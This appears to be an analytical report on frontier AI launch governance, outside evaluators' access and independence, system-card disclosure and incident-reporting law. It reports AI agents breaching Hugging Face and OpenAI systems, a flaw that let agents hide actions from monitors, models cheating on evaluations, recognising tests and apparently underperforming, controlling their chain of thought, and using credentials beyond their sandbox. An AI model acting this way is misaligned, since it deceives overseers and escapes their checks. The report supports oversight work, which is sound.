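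The launch manager should still take part in the decision, because testers seldom know what a delay costs or what the company has promised customers. One workable rule is to require agreement from both the launch manager and someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the date before launching with an open anomaly. Either could hold the launch for a few days, and the board would decide on anything longer. Without this limit, a tester could stop a product over almost anything, and the company would soon take the veto away.

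Companies differ in how much power they give people outside the launch team. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements these policies share, but people who oversee a decision may not have the power to stop it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those leaders, and in September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The advisory group knows the most about the tests but can't block a launch, and the directors who can will probably hear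 only about problems that someone has reported to them.

It is not clear how often that happens, because OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 account that safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which suggests that some are not. In July 2026, OpenAI had also split up its preparedness team and given biological and cyber risks to separate owners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article criticizes the change for leaving no single team with a view of all the risks. Specialists may well understand their own risks better this way, but an agent that deletes a log for unknown reasons is neither a biological risk nor clearly a cyber one, so it could easily end up with no owner.

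At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive normally approve risk reports jointly, so either can in principle refuse. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve a decision only if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, but is still a senior figure in a company that wants to launch.

The February 2025 version of Google's framework required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels. Google named several internal councils that might play this role but didn't say which would handle a given model. The requirement applied only to models that had reached one of the listed levels, and an unexplained deletion wouldn't put the coding agent in that group.

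All these people work for the company or sit on bodies linked to it. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was up to OpenAI, because rivals that are further behind might launch a similar model. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute made much the same point in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, calling for independent regulators to check developers' work. A regulator with the power to stop a launch would not lose sales by doing so, but it would first need to learn about the anomaly.

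### The case for releasing anyway

The calculation for the coding agent left out what customers lose by waiting. Suppose the new agent saves them $2 more per task than the one they use now. At a million tasks a day, a 15-day hold would cost them $30 million. If the company's $150 million is also a real loss, the harm would have to exceed $2.25 billion to justify the hold, instead of $1.875 billion. If the new agent saved them $20 more per task, the threshold would be $5.625 billion. For a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws before criminals do, a delay could lead to deaths or let attacks succeed. Critics of delays are right that these losses are real even though nobody can identify the people who bear them.

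However, part of the company's loss from a hold may not be a loss to society. If customers buy a rival's agent during the hold, they still get their work done, and the money has mostly moved from one company to another. The company still loses the sale, which is one more reason it will launch earlier than it should.

A stronger argument for releasing is that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI argues in its account of the GPT-4o update that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. The numbers for the coding agent support this. At one deletion in 40,000 runs, testers doing 2,000 runs a day would need about 500 days to collect another 25 cases. Customers running a million tasks a day would produce that many on the first day, which might be enough to make the pattern obvious.

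Learning from release assumes that someone would notice if an agent deleted a log. A customer may not find out until something else goes wrong, and may then blame a colleague or the disk. The company would need to record deletions automatically and have people ready to read the records, which costs money just as the launch team moves on to the next product. An agent can also do things that nobody can reverse, which was David Robinson's objection to learning from release.

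A limited release can provide most of the same information at less risk. If volunteers gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, the company could expect 25 deletions in ten days. If its software kept a copy of every deleted file, nobody would lose a log. The company could choose the number of volunteers according to how many cases its investigators needed. The main drawback is that people who volunteer to try new software may not resemble customers with old machines and nearly full disks.

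OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before launch, but the company learned how serious the model's sycophancy was only after releasing it. A few days of testing or a trial with a small group of volunteers might have shown this earlier. Releasing a model to learn about its problems is easier to justify when testers have followed up every warning they already have.

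### Holding a model inside the company

A company that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that in November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models much more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the safety problems had a technical solution, while others weren't convinced.

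Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives underestimated the risks. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not be typical of companies with thousands of staff, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But some of their concerns match what the companies' leaders were saying in public. Anthropic's chief executive had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and its head of alignment research repeated the claim. So employees and leaders seem to disagree less about whether the danger exists than about whether leaders will act on it when a launch is at stake. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

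A company that can't explain an anomaly can restrict the model to internal use, where it can keep learning from the model and use it for research without exposing customers. Some people who spoke to Mills saw this as a solution, with the companies offering outsiders the benefits through narrower products. But an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this, since a model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

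A company that holds a model needs to specify what staff may do with it in the meantime. If the coding agent has learned to hide its mistakes, it would be risky for the company's own engineers to be its first users, because they might ask it to work on the monitoring software meant to catch it. The company could limit the agent to sealed test machines until the investigation ends. That would also keep staff from depending on it for their daily work, since staff who depend on it have their own reasons to want the investigation closed.

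## Giving outside evaluators enough time, access and independence

Outside evaluators have no sales to lose, unlike the people who decide on the coding agent's launch, so they can ask awkward questions with less risk than an employee can. How much this helps depends on how much time they get, what they can see, what they may publish, and who pays or invites them. The company usually sets all these terms.

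Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. If an Anthropic employee had reached the same view, customers and regulators would probably never have heard about it. The review came out on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model, so it could improve later risk reports but not the decision to launch.

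Outside evaluators can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the coding agent deletes a log, the developer can check whether its own earlier models did the same. An evaluator who has read several companies' transcripts may know whether agents in general do this, which would help to show whether one company's test is at fault.

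Evaluators have the most freedom after a model is released, because they can test it without anyone's permission. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, and only the three on Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. Before release, only the developer can supply the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give pre-release access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to the short testing periods and limited access that testers complain about.

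### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

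| Visit | Transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens (word fragments) per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | 400 million |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to find agents that attacked and miss those that read the message board and did something else. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board and shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

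Wijk and colleagues then checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other evaluators could use the same method when a company gives them data, since they normally can't tell what is missing without a second record to compare it with.

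The extra days changed what the investigators thought had happened. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was a phase of some project, but on the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. This agent had handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Cotra told the newspaper that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If they had finished on 31 July as planned, they might have published a report that missed one of the main organisers.

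With more time, the investigators could also have relied less on their AI analysts. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst wrote this up without making clear that the agent was being deceptive.

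Access was a harder problem, and extra days couldn't solve it. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of OpenAI's research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is reasonable, but it ruled out experiments like the UK AI Security Institute's on Mythos 5, in which researchers changed what that model knew and watched whether it still attacked. The investigators could read what the agents had written and talk to OpenAI's researchers, nine of them in some depth, but they couldn't test an explanation on the model responsible.

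OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they concealed what they did or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. The inquiry did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The day before the agreement, METR had published a post saying that a thorough investigation should answer all of these.

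The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It ended on 13 July, before the agents had finished breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that this later break-in probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

### How independent the inquiry was

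METR depends on the companies much more for access than for money. It took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. That is probably not enough to sway it, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and could have paid for the credits itself. But it couldn't have bought the transcripts anywhere, or made OpenAI raise its usage limit tenfold.

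METR says in a footnote to the report that its investigators knew the report might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. METR has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove, and few organisations would admit to one this plainly, but readers can't tell which decisions it affected.

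OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. In response to its other feedback, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They were free to describe the terms of the work, and they state at the top of the report that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

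Some critics say the inquiry was not meaningfully independent, because the company under investigation chose the questions, could redact the answers and could choose not to invite the investigators back. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disputes that trade secrets require such terms. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

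METR says in its defence that OpenAI let outsiders in early, answered their questions and gave them more data when they asked. It also thinks that companies need some reason to share bad news while they are free to keep it to themselves. That argument has some force, because without METR and Redwood the public would have had only OpenAI's own account in August. The investigators also disagreed with that account about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. So their analysis seems to have been fairly independent, although they did not independently choose what to analyse. The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did that week, but almost none about whether OpenAI handled the warnings well, because its terms excluded that question.

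### What evaluators say about short tests before release

Since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR has warned readers not to expect too much from its pre-release work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that people should not think of it as having "audited" either model. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release.

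METR's later reports are much more detailed but have similar limits. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of surviving on its own outside human control. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

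An unexplained anomaly can undermine an assurance like that. Suppose an outside evaluator asks the coding agent's company whether it knows of any evidence that the agent hides its mistakes. The manager who answers may never have heard about the deleted log, or may have read only an entry saying that the agent "cleaned up a temporary file". The manager would honestly say no, and the evaluator would publish a reassuring conclusion. The evaluator would do better to ask for the list of open anomalies.

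In June 2026, METR's main test of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't give a usable answer. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures a robust measurement. METR based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

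METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review METR's report only for confidential information, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

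METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

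Apollo reportedly decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Apollo couldn't get meaningful results from such testing because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. The essay argues that this should have been treated as a warning but instead appeared as a procedural footnote. Anthropic's system card for the model does list Apollo's testing, and has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

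Apollo was right not to offer a conclusion it couldn't support. With more time, it might have built tests that were harder for the model to recognise as tests. But a company under pressure to launch can easily treat "no assessment" as "no problems found". To prevent this, the company's test plan could require it to count the evidence as missing when an outside evaluator can't reach a conclusion, and then either extend the test or explain publicly why it is launching without that evidence.

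### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies for longer and see more of their systems. METR and Redwood had already tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

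The publishing terms were stricter than in the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, seven weeks before the summary, so customers had to decide whether to trust the company's monitoring without knowing what the researchers had found.

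Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A different scope for each assessor, agreed with OpenAI |
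| Veto over reports | None | The assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights, so METR's arrangement is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats outside evaluators in general.

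The terms OpenAI sets for outside evaluators vary widely. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October.

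Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. This may well make the models safer, but it also makes Goodfire partly a supplier to OpenAI. An evaluator that has helped correct a model's behaviour may find it awkward to report that the correction failed.

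Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some good protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

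The rule about employees keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also hide the effects of a deadline. An engineer might tell Apollo that a manager asked the team to keep a test running because a launch was close. If the manager said this in a corridor, there may be no document to support it, and OpenAI may not want to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that it had been unable to establish something. Much of what outsiders still don't know about the Hugging Face breach is of this kind.

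Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but says the terms don't meet the pledge. Mother Jones argues that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the assessors investigate for their work to be truly independent.

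Companies have reasons for some of these limits. Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Delaying a report briefly can also protect customers if it describes a security flaw the company hasn't yet fixed.

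But the right to ask for a delay matters a great deal when a launch is near. None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a release, so evaluators influence the decision mainly through what they tell the company and the public. If a company can postpone a critical report by three weeks and launch in two, the public will learn about the problem too late to pressure the company before the launch. Any delay should therefore have a fixed limit, and the evaluator should be free to disclose that a delay is in force. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the four agreements, which was too soon for an assessment lasting months to inform the decision.

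Better access can partly make up for a shortage of time. The outside team with four days and 500 runs a day had only an 18% chance of seeing the coding agent delete a log. If the company gave the team its entry for the anomaly, along with the transcript and the copy of the disk, the team could spend all 2,000 runs investigating the cause, starting with the nearly full disk, instead of having to find the deletion again. By sharing the entry, the company would give up only the chance of keeping the anomaly from outsiders. Even so, four days is far less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

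### The White House deadline for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They must also form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

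An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month to learn what standards it should check. The dates also leave open whether auditors can see unreleased models, publish what they find or ask for a launch to wait. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who causes an expensive delay may lose the contract. The White House could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep an auditor for several years and explain publicly why they dismissed one.

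An audit of internal controls would also cover different things from a test of a model. In the coding agent's case, an auditor could check whether the testers got their 20 days, whether the deleted log had an owner and whether anyone lowered its severity without new evidence. The auditor probably wouldn't find out why the agent deleted the log. The audit would still be useful, because deadline pressure often leads people to skip steps, and an auditor can notice a skipped step without understanding the model.

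OpenAI says its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If so, the accord may allow a company to negotiate separately with each outside evaluator over what that evaluator can examine. A proposed law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Until such a law passes, a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can usually end the arrangement.

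### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks outside testing just before a launch comes too late. After the Hugging Face breach, he wrote that a smart, misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already", so public release is no longer the most important barrier. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025. The breach supports both arguments, since a test tied to a launch would never have covered the research model behind most of the attack.

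Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time. If the outside team tested the coding agent for 40 working days during training, still with 500 runs a day, it could do 20,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one deletion would rise from 18% to 86%. The team could look for the cause while the developers could still change the training.

The results would come from checkpoints, though, so someone would still have to test the finished model. If the team already knew what triggered the deletions, it could check in a fraction of a day whether the final version still made them. It would need longer to look for anything new.

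Testing during training would reduce the pressure of a launch date but not remove it. Stopping is easier at that stage because nobody has sent out launch invitations or promised customers a product. But a pause leaves expensive chips idle, and if the launch date doesn't move, each week of pause leaves one less week for the final tests. A manager may also find it easy to put off a decision during training, because a later checkpoint might always behave better. Evaluators would need the company to respond to them at fixed points, such as the safety reviews that OpenAI now holds before staff can use a model.

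METR has also tried assessments that aren't tied to individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it assessed the agents that four companies were using internally in February and March 2026, regardless of what they planned to launch. It says the companies gave it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. The companies may have been more willing to agree to this because no launch depended on the result. The drawback, as with Anthropic's regular risk reports, is that a new model can come out between assessments.

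Early testing can make later results harder to interpret. If the outside team reports that the agent deletes logs, the developers may train it on that exact task until it stops. The agent might learn to leave logs alone, or it might learn to recognise the test, and a clean result with the final version wouldn't show which. So the outside team should keep some of its tasks secret until training ends, including tasks that test for other ways of hiding a mistake, such as editing a log instead of deleting it.

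## Reporting what is still unexplained

Outside evaluators get access to only some models, often for a few days, so most people who use the coding agent will learn about the deleted log only if the company tells them. Suppose the company decides to launch without knowing the cause. It has run the agent for the four extra days its plan required and seen no more deletions. That makes one deletion in 48,000 runs, which brings the upper limit on the deletion rate just below 1 in 10,000. The company now has to decide what to report in its system card.

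### A model entry for the coding agent

A customer should be able to tell from the entry whether the problem affects them, and an outside expert should be able to suggest a test that the company missed. The entry therefore has to state what the agent did and how often, which checkpoint did it, what the testers tried and which explanations remain. It should also name the safeguard that stands in for an explanation, and say what would make the company withdraw the model. For the coding agent, it might read:

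> In 48,000 ordinary test runs of the version now on sale, the agent once deleted a log that its task did not mention. Testers may have missed some deletions in the first 10,000 runs, where they only searched the transcripts for deletion commands. For the other 38,000, they compared the disks before and after each run. When they repeated the original task, the agent deleted the log in 12 of 100 runs with a nearly full disk and in none of 100 with a half-empty one. Testers spent ten working days looking for the cause and ruled out a faulty clean-up tool, but they do not know whether the agent was making room or hiding a mistake. The software now keeps a copy, off the customer's machine, of every file the agent deletes or edits. The company will withdraw the agent if, per million tasks, it deletes more than 100 files that the task did not mention, or if any deleted log turns out to have recorded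 a mistake that the agent did not report.

The entry gives both rates so that customers with nearly full disks know they are more exposed. The safeguard covers both remaining explanations. The copies have to go elsewhere because a full disk has no room for them.

At a million tasks a day, the company should expect about 21 deletions daily, and the upper limit is about 99. A withdrawal condition of "any further deletion" would be sensible for a small trial, but would probably end a full launch within hours.

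The one reason to withhold a detail briefly is that an intruder who wants a log erased could learn from this entry to fill the disk first. The company could warn customers privately and publish the detail once the copying works.

Deadline pressure tends to produce vaguer entries, such as "in rare cases the agent may remove files, and we continue to investigate". Nothing that happens after launch could prove this sentence false. It gives no rate and no date for an answer, and it could describe either a harmless habit or an agent that conceals its errors.

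### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card of 3 September 2026 reports a result that the company could not explain. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, so the company tests whether a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI gives the model a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

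OpenAI writes that it is "actively investigating the causes" of the increase. It is fairly confident that it did not cause the increase by grading the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. The ability grew during reinforcement learning and is correlated with Astra's greater skill at solving problems without written reasoning.

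This is good disclosure of what OpenAI saw and how often. But the discussion of the result leaves out the basis for the two confident statements, when OpenAI first noticed the increase, and how many days it had spent looking for the cause. A reader can't tell whether the investigation was nearly finished at launch or had barely begun.

OpenAI relies partly on monitors that also see the model's actions. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, a specialised monitor that saw everything caught almost every attempt. However, some attempts avoided the top-priority grade that pages the security team in OpenAI's working system. The card's closest equivalent to a withdrawal condition is OpenAI's promise not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

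The card also mentions smaller oddities. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall but more flags for searching for credentials, and OpenAI doesn't say why. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI had also noticed agents contacting other agents that worked for the same user, and it acknowledges that none of its measurements captures this behavior.

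The card is more precise about how much time outside testers had than about how much OpenAI's own testers had. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because the period was short and Astra often mentioned being tested. The UK AI Security Institute was still running experiments to find out whether Astra attacked outsiders only when it thought they were simulated, and OpenAI disclosed that this question was still open at launch.

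OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to the card, which helps anyone checking it later. On 22 September, for example, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. According to the list, OpenAI also removed a chart about models' reasoning on how they are graded, to reduce confusion. Readers of the new version can't see what the chart showed, so reviewers should save a copy of the card on launch day.

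### Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2

Another puzzle, reported in Anthropic's November 2026 card, is that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For one of the card's measures of evaluation awareness, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts from an automatic audit, and a judge scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds the card unclear about how common the awareness was, and says it gives little or no estimate of how much better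 or worse the awareness made the model behave.

The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Assuming it never does this when it suspects a test, its rate in the other scenarios would be about 5% if it suspected a test in 43% of all scenarios. The rate would be about 78% if it suspected one in 96%, as a pre-release version did in the UK institute's testing. These recognition rates come from different tests and the assumption is extreme, so neither result is a forecast, but they show that a customer can learn little from the 3.1% alone.

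In place of an explanation, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security. This is a reasonable substitute, since a model may be less suspicious during ordinary work than in an audit. Three outside groups tested the model before release, but a reader can't learn from their names alone how long each had or what it left unfinished. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the section on alignment risk as a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment, so a reader also needs the earlier one.

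Both companies disclosed an uncomfortable finding and gave figures for it. OpenAI stated more clearly that it didn't know the cause, while Anthropic was more explicit that the finding might make its other results less reliable. On the points discussed here, neither company gave a measurable condition for withdrawing its model.

Cards can also leave results unexplained when they look reassuring. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra doing slightly worse than its predecessor, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, and wishes OpenAI were more curious about falling scores. A launch team has little reason to question a lower score on a dangerous skill, so cards should list unexpected falls as well as rises.

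### Reporting duties in December 2026

A company has some legal reasons to be accurate in a system card. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a developer can publish it as part of the card, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any outside involvement. The law also forbids developers to lie about those risks or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes.

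The duty to report incidents is separate. The three types of incident that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists under SB 53 all involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A fourth category in the Act matters more for testing. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage, from one incident.

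New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk explains that the act puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers".

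| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500m in annual revenue | Much the same, for models developed or operated in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What event | The four categories above | Closely follows California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
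| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation, for large developers | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

New York's original bill allowed fines of $10m and $30m, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also notes that the White House has tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, so a company should check that both laws still apply.

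### Whether the company must report the deleted log

Incidents during internal testing can require a report. Under the New York law, a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. But if the coding agent made the deletion only to free disk space, none of the three systems requires an incident report, because the deletion hurt nobody.

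If the agent was hiding a mistake, California's fourth category comes closer to applying. The testers had not designed the task to provoke deception, and the log might count as part of the company's monitoring. But concealing one programming error hardly shows a greater risk of 50 deaths, so the category probably still doesn't apply.

Suppose testing begins on Monday 1 March 2027 and testers find the deleted log on Friday 5 March. On 19 March they show that the agent disables security monitoring to hide its errors, which the company accepts is serious enough to report. California's 15-day reporting deadline, counted from 19 March, would be 3 April, about a week after the 20-day test period ends. If the 15 days ran from 5 March instead, the deadline would be 20 March, in time to affect the launch. The later date is more likely, because an anomaly with an unknown cause is arguably not yet a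 critical safety incident.

New York's 72-hour reporting period would end on 22 March. In announcing the law, Governor Hochul's office said the period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred. So in both states, a company that investigates slowly may get to report later.

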